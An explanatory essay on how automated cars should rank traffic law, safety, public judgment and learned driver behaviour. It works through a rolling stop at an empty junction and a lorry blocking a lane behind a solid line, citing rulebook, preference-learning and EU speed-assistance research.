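Motorists outnumber people who don't drive, so a vote on speeding can favour those who gain from it. Making the sample representative doesn't solve this. Suppose a quarter of adults don't drive and all of them reject speeding as a way to keep traffic flowing. If 68% of drivers support it, as on the RAC's panel, it still wins 51% of the vote. Children, who are at risk on the same streets, aren't counted.

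Holding separate workshops for non-drivers, as in Leicester, makes their views visible but not decisive. The red line that a vehicle should protect all road users equally does more for them, because it limits what a majority can choose. Some participants in the bus workshops opposed even that. They thought people who behave illegally, such as a moped rider following too closely, were "fair game" in an accident. Another participant wanted the bus to protect everybody, including people who cross the road stupidly.

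Those who design an exercise also influence its result. Nick Reed co-wrote the proposal for ethical goal functions, led the bus study and, with three others, wrote the government's workshop report. Because he helped to frame the problem each time, similar findings are weaker confirmation than they would be from independent teams. His experience is an obvious reason to involve him, and nothing suggests that he steered the answers. Another team could repeat the workshops with a different explanation of the benchmark and see whether support still rises to 73%.

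Giving participants more time might also help. In 2018 the British government and its partners commissioned Traverse's *CAV public acceptability dialogue*, which brought together more than 150 people in five places. Each attended three workshops over several weeks, including a full-day session. Unlike a single session, this format gives people time to think and lets researchers check whether an opinion lasts. It also costs more and excludes people who can't spare the time.

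Ministers are free to ignore the public's views. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), the findings of the six workshops will inform the safety principles. The draft principles describe behaviour and reject the average driver as the standard, as participants wanted, but the department had other reasons for both decisions. Participants also asked for concrete, measurable criteria, but the draft sets no numerical safety target.

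Parliament will vote on the final principles, so the public has some control over the people who write them. The department could strengthen that control by publishing, next to each principle, what people said about it in the workshops and consultations and why ministers agreed or disagreed. Someone who wanted a stricter rule for cars near schools could then find out who rejected it and why.

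## Combining law, public judgment and learning in one ordering

Parliament and public workshops will not set a weight for every gap between a moving car and a parked van. Recordings of drivers contain thousands of these gaps, but they are a poor guide to how strictly a car should obey the law. Several designs therefore use law, public judgment and data to set different parts of the ordering.

Two cases show how these designs differ. One is the empty junction, where a full stop takes about three seconds longer than a roll. In the other, a parked lorry blocks the lane, and the car can pass only by crossing a solid line into the clear opposite lane. The local law in this case, unlike Britain's, makes no exception for passing stationary vehicles, so a car that obeys it has to wait until the lorry leaves, which could take an hour.

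### Fixed upper ranks and learned lower ones

Censi and colleagues write the safety rules at the top of their rulebook by hand and learn some of the lower rules from observed behaviour. They argue that this keeps the car safe even with adversarial data, such as recordings doctored to make it misbehave. Suppose somebody adds 10,000 fake trips in which drivers knock cyclists aside to save a second. A program that learned all its weights from the trips would give cyclists' safety a lower weight. If the collision rule is fixed at the top, the fake trips can still raise the priority of time over comfort, but a trajectory that hits a cyclist will always rank below any that hits nobody.

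They also prove that a manufacturer can change a rulebook in three ways without reversing any preference between two trajectories that the original rulebook already settled. The manufacturer may add a priority between two rules that had none, merge tied rules into one, or add a new rule below all the others. A regulator could therefore publish the upper part of an ordering and leave each manufacturer to complete the rest.

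The protection fails if the scores at the top measure the wrong thing. For unavoidable collisions, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A cyclist who rides into a ditch to avoid the car receives no energy from it, so the car has committed no violation by that measure and the learned rules determine what it does.

The car also has to perceive the scene correctly. If its sensors miss the cyclist, every trajectory gets a perfect score on the collision rule, and the car uses the lower rules to choose among them as though the road were empty. A fixed speed-limit rule has the same weakness. If the car has the wrong limit, like those the Tesla displayed in Brussels, following the rule strictly gives the wrong speed.

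Finally, learning must not change what the higher rules mean, which can happen if the car learns its minimum clearance from data. With a minimum of 1.5 metres, passing at 0.8 metres has a violation score of 0.7. If impatient drivers in the data bring the minimum down to 0.7 metres, the same pass scores zero, although no rule has changed rank. The proof doesn't cover this, because redefining a rule isn't one of the three permitted changes. A regulator could prevent it by setting a floor for the learned minimum.

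The car's behaviour at the empty junction depends on how much of the ordering is fixed. If only human safety is fixed and the rest is learned from drivers, the car will roll through, but if traffic law is also fixed above time, it will stop. In the blocked lane, fixing the law above time keeps the car behind the lorry for the whole hour. In an example with a stationary obstacle, Censi and colleagues rank getting past it above keeping to the lane, so a car using their ordering would cross the line. But the same priority could also make it cross the line to overtake a queue at a red light, unless the rule distinguishes a queue from an obstacle.

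### Learning only among lawful behaviours

Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, start with the law and let people's preferences decide only what it leaves open. They write each traffic rule in temporal logic, a formal language for what must hold at some time or at all times. In simple form, their stop-sign rule is

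eventually always (in the stopping position and speed = 0), and always (speed ≥ 0).

The car must come to rest in the right place, stay there until the recording ends, and never reverse. A trajectory's score is the margin by which it satisfies the formula. Unlike with violation scores, higher is better, and a negative score means the trajectory violates the formula. "And" and "always" take the lowest score among their parts, while "eventually" takes the highest. The program then learns a positive weight for each part.

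Their second rule, for a pedestrian crossing, makes the arithmetic easier to follow. While somebody is crossing, the car must stay short of the crossing and below a set speed. Leaving out the timing, the score is

min(w₁ · metres short of the crossing, w₂ · km/h below the set speed).

Suppose trip A stays 4 metres short and 2 km/h below the set speed, while trip B stays 2 metres short and 6 km/h below. Each trip's score is the smaller of its two weighted margins, so with equal weights of 1, both score 2. If a passenger prefers B, weights of 3 and 1 match her preference, since A scores 2 and B scores 6. Weights of 1 and 3 would favour A, by 4 to 2. Trip C stays 4 metres short but exceeds the set speed by 1 km/h, so it scores −w₂, which is negative for every positive weight, and C can never beat A or B.

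The stop sign needs an extra step because a stationary car, with a speed of exactly zero, meets the speed condition with no margin. Every full stop would score zero at best, and the weights couldn't distinguish between them. Karagulle and colleagues replace the speed condition with a switch worth plus infinity when the car is stationary and minus infinity when it is moving. A rolling stop then scores minus infinity whatever the weights. Full stops can still differ in how the car approaches and where it comes to rest, and the passenger's preferences determine how they rank. If she says she prefers a rolling stop to a full stop, no weights can fit that answer, and the program fits as many of her other answers as it can.

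Eight people aged 25 to 35 took part in the experiments. For each of the two rules, they chose one trajectory from each of 50 simulated pairs, all of them lawful. The program learned from 35 pairs and predicted the choices for the other 15. At the stop sign it was right 77% of the time, about the same as two standard methods (76% and 77%). At the crossing it was right 91% of the time, compared with 88% and 89% for the other methods. The guarantee therefore didn't noticeably reduce accuracy, at least for this small group.

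Using one participant's data, Karagulle and colleagues also tested which trajectory each method would choose when only one of a pair was lawful. After training on lawful pairs alone, the standard methods chose the lawful trajectory 40% and 31% of the time, while the new method always did. The new method's perfect score follows from its mathematics, so it mainly confirms that the program works. The standard methods' low scores aren't evidence of a preference for rolling stops, because their training data contained no violations. When the researchers added 50 pairs with one lawful and one unlawful trajectory to that data, the standard methods reached 87% and 100%, though even the method that reached 100% isn't guaranteed to choose lawfully on a new pair.

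The method depends on someone writing the right formula. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) extended it to rankings and demonstrations, and tested it on Formula 1 races at Monza. The paper's formula for a good race, learned from three earlier years, ordered 85% of pairs of cars correctly in the 2025 race. Without the part about lap times, the formula fitted the earlier races better but ordered only 65% of pairs correctly in 2025. That comparison included cars that failed to start or finish. A traffic formula with a missing part could go wrong in a similar way, and the guarantee would still hold for the incomplete formula.

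This car always stops at the empty junction, though a passenger in a hurry can teach it to stop more briskly. The developer also doesn't need recordings of lawful drivers, which is an advantage where lawful examples are as scarce as full stops were in Tesla's data. A simulator can produce as many full stops as people are willing to compare, though Karagulle and colleagues found that comparing even 50 pairs could be overwhelming.

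The blocked lane is harder. If the formula covers the solid line but not progress, waiting is lawful and crossing isn't, so the car waits whatever people prefer. Suppose the developer adds a requirement to reach the end of the street within five minutes. Both choices now violate the formula, so both scores are negative and the weights decide between them. But the program learned those weights from comparisons of lawful trajectories, and nobody was asked which violation is worse. The guarantee still holds, but it doesn't help when every available choice violates the formula.

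### A lawful default that people can override

Since July 2024, every new car in the European Union has had to include intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which identifies the speed limit from road signs, maps or both and reacts when the driver exceeds it. Manufacturers can choose a sound, a vibration, an accelerator that pushes back against the driver's foot, or a control that slows the car. The driver can override even that control by pressing the pedal a little deeper, according to the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*.

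The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) also requires an off switch. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), the system turns back on each time the driver starts the car. Every trip therefore starts with the law ranked above saving time, and a driver who wants the opposite order has to switch the system off again.

It isn't clear how often drivers do so. The Commission's regulation requires manufacturers to report how much driving takes place with the system off and how much with the limit overridden. National authorities had to send the Commission the totals every six months for two years from July 2024, but it does not seem to have published them. *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey*, from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, reports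 that 16% of more than 500 lorry drivers said they switched ISA off, compared with 56% for lane keeping. ETSC's *Response to the draft delegated act on Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA)* cites a survey by the carmakers' association ACEA, which found that drivers would be 90% likely to switch off a system that used sounds. The 16% and 90% figures aren't comparable, since the first is what lorry drivers report doing and the second is a prediction about the most annoying kind of warning.

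Evidence on safety is also incomplete. ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance set for launch on all new EU vehicle types* projects that systems that cut engine power at the limit could reduce road deaths by 20%, but manufacturers may fit weaker systems that only warn. Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management*, collected the experiences of 13 commercial fleets that used the stronger kind. The fleets largely found that it meaningfully reduced speeding. But their managers chose to install it, and employees have reasons to comply that private drivers lack.

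The drivers who switch the system off may also be the ones who need it most. Suppose it is projected to reduce deaths by 20% if everyone uses it, but 16% of drivers switch it off, and 40% of the lives it would save depend on those drivers using it. The reduction then shrinks to 12%.

Removing the override would cause other problems, because drivers may use it when the car has the wrong limit as well as when they want to speed. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reported that Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, worries that drivers who see wrong limits will lose confidence in ISA and switch it off. Interviews for the University of Sheffield's *Promoting Intelligent Speed Assistance to Reduce UK Road Traffic Crashes* (2025) suggest that ISA can be made compulsory only if drivers can override it. To learn from overrides, an engineer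 would have to distinguish drivers correcting a wrong limit from drivers choosing to speed. That would be difficult, since the Commission's regulation largely prevents ISA from keeping records of individual speeding incidents.

The same regulation allows ISA to switch off without telling the driver while an automated system controls the speed. A lawful default for automated cars would therefore need a separate rule. A car with this default would stop at the empty junction unless somebody inside intervened, and probably few people would press a button to save three seconds. The three quarters of drivers who don't want a limiter they can't override might accept this default more readily than a fixed rule.

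In the blocked lane, an override works well if the person at the wheel is alert and can see the road ahead and judge whether the lorry is likely to move and whether anything is coming. In a driverless taxi, the passenger may be asleep or a child, so somebody else has to decide. Even an alert passenger shouldn't be able to override every rule, because other people share the risk. A regulator could allow an override for the solid line but not for the stop sign.

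### Review by an accountable body

Another option is to treat the ordering inferred from drivers as a proposal. The developer would list each departure from the enacted ordering, with the circumstances, the size of the violation and who bears the risk. An accountable body, such as a vehicle approval authority overseen by ministers, would then accept, amend or reject each departure. No developer seems to have submitted a learned ordering in this way.

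The proposal for the empty junction might state that most drivers roll through the stop sign and save about three seconds. The authority could reject it to protect cyclists whom the car might detect late. It might also conclude that the junction has the wrong sign. If visibility is good and crashes are rare, the road authority could replace the stop sign with a give-way sign, which would let human drivers roll through legally too.

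For the blocked lane, the authority could accept the departure with conditions. Suppose passing the lorry takes 45 metres of road at 30 km/h. In the 5.4 seconds this takes, an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 75 metres, so the automated car needs at least 120 metres of clear road ahead, plus a margin. The authority can use recordings of drivers to estimate how large a margin works in practice, then set the minimum and refuse the exception to a car whose sensors don't reach that far.

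A full review would be manageable only if the ordering is fairly simple. Censi and colleagues expect to need about 200 rules, which would make 19,900 pairs whose priority somebody might have to check. They would organise these rules into about a dozen groups, which would make only 66 pairs. Later changes would need another review only if they altered a rule or reversed an approved priority, since the changes covered by Censi and colleagues' proof leave settled preferences intact.

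A car that runs on a neural network may have no list of priorities to submit, but the authority could still test its behaviour. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that rejects a trajectory if a controller can find another one for the same car that violates the approved ordering less. If the solid line ranks above progress, a car that crosses it to get past the lorry fails, because it could have waited. Once the authority has approved the exception, crossing is acceptable and a car that waits fails. The test needs only the car's trajectory, a description of the scene and a model of how the car moves, so it works whatever software is driving.

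European regulators are already reviewing one disputed priority, although Tesla proposed it directly. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), ETSC calls on the European Commission and member states to reject two speed-related functions in FSD (Supervised). Member states may vote on the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). A vote on the whole system is a clumsy way to settle a single priority. It would be better if a government could approve the system but reject the speed offset.

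### Who can authorise an exception?

The two cases differ most in how much harm strict obedience can do. At the empty junction, the car loses at most a few seconds each time, so a fixed legal rank does little harm even if the stop is pointless. In the blocked lane, the delay has no upper limit and affects everyone behind the car, who may include an ambulance crew. A legal rule is therefore safer to fix strictly where the harm from obeying it is small and predictable, but somebody needs the power to make an exception where that harm can keep growing.

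Censi and colleagues don't name anyone who could authorise a single exception. Legislators can write common exceptions into traffic law, as Britain has done for stationary vehicles. An approval authority can grant exceptions where the law gives it that power, and can limit them to cars that have been shown to use them safely.

Neither can help a car that is already stuck behind a lorry nobody planned for, but a remote technical supervisor, as in Germany, can. But getting an answer takes time, and a supervisor who handles hundreds of requests a day may start approving them without looking closely. Companies also have a reason to hire supervisors who keep the cars moving, so the authority should be able to inspect the supervisors' decisions.

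Those decisions could improve the ordering. Suppose supervisors receive 1,000 requests to cross a solid line around a parked vehicle and approve 980. Their decisions are better evidence than ordinary trips, because in each case a person who wasn't in a hurry looked at the scene and knew which rule the car would break. The authority could use them to propose a standing exception. The 20 refusals may be the most useful, because they show which cases the exception must exclude, such as a police roadblock.
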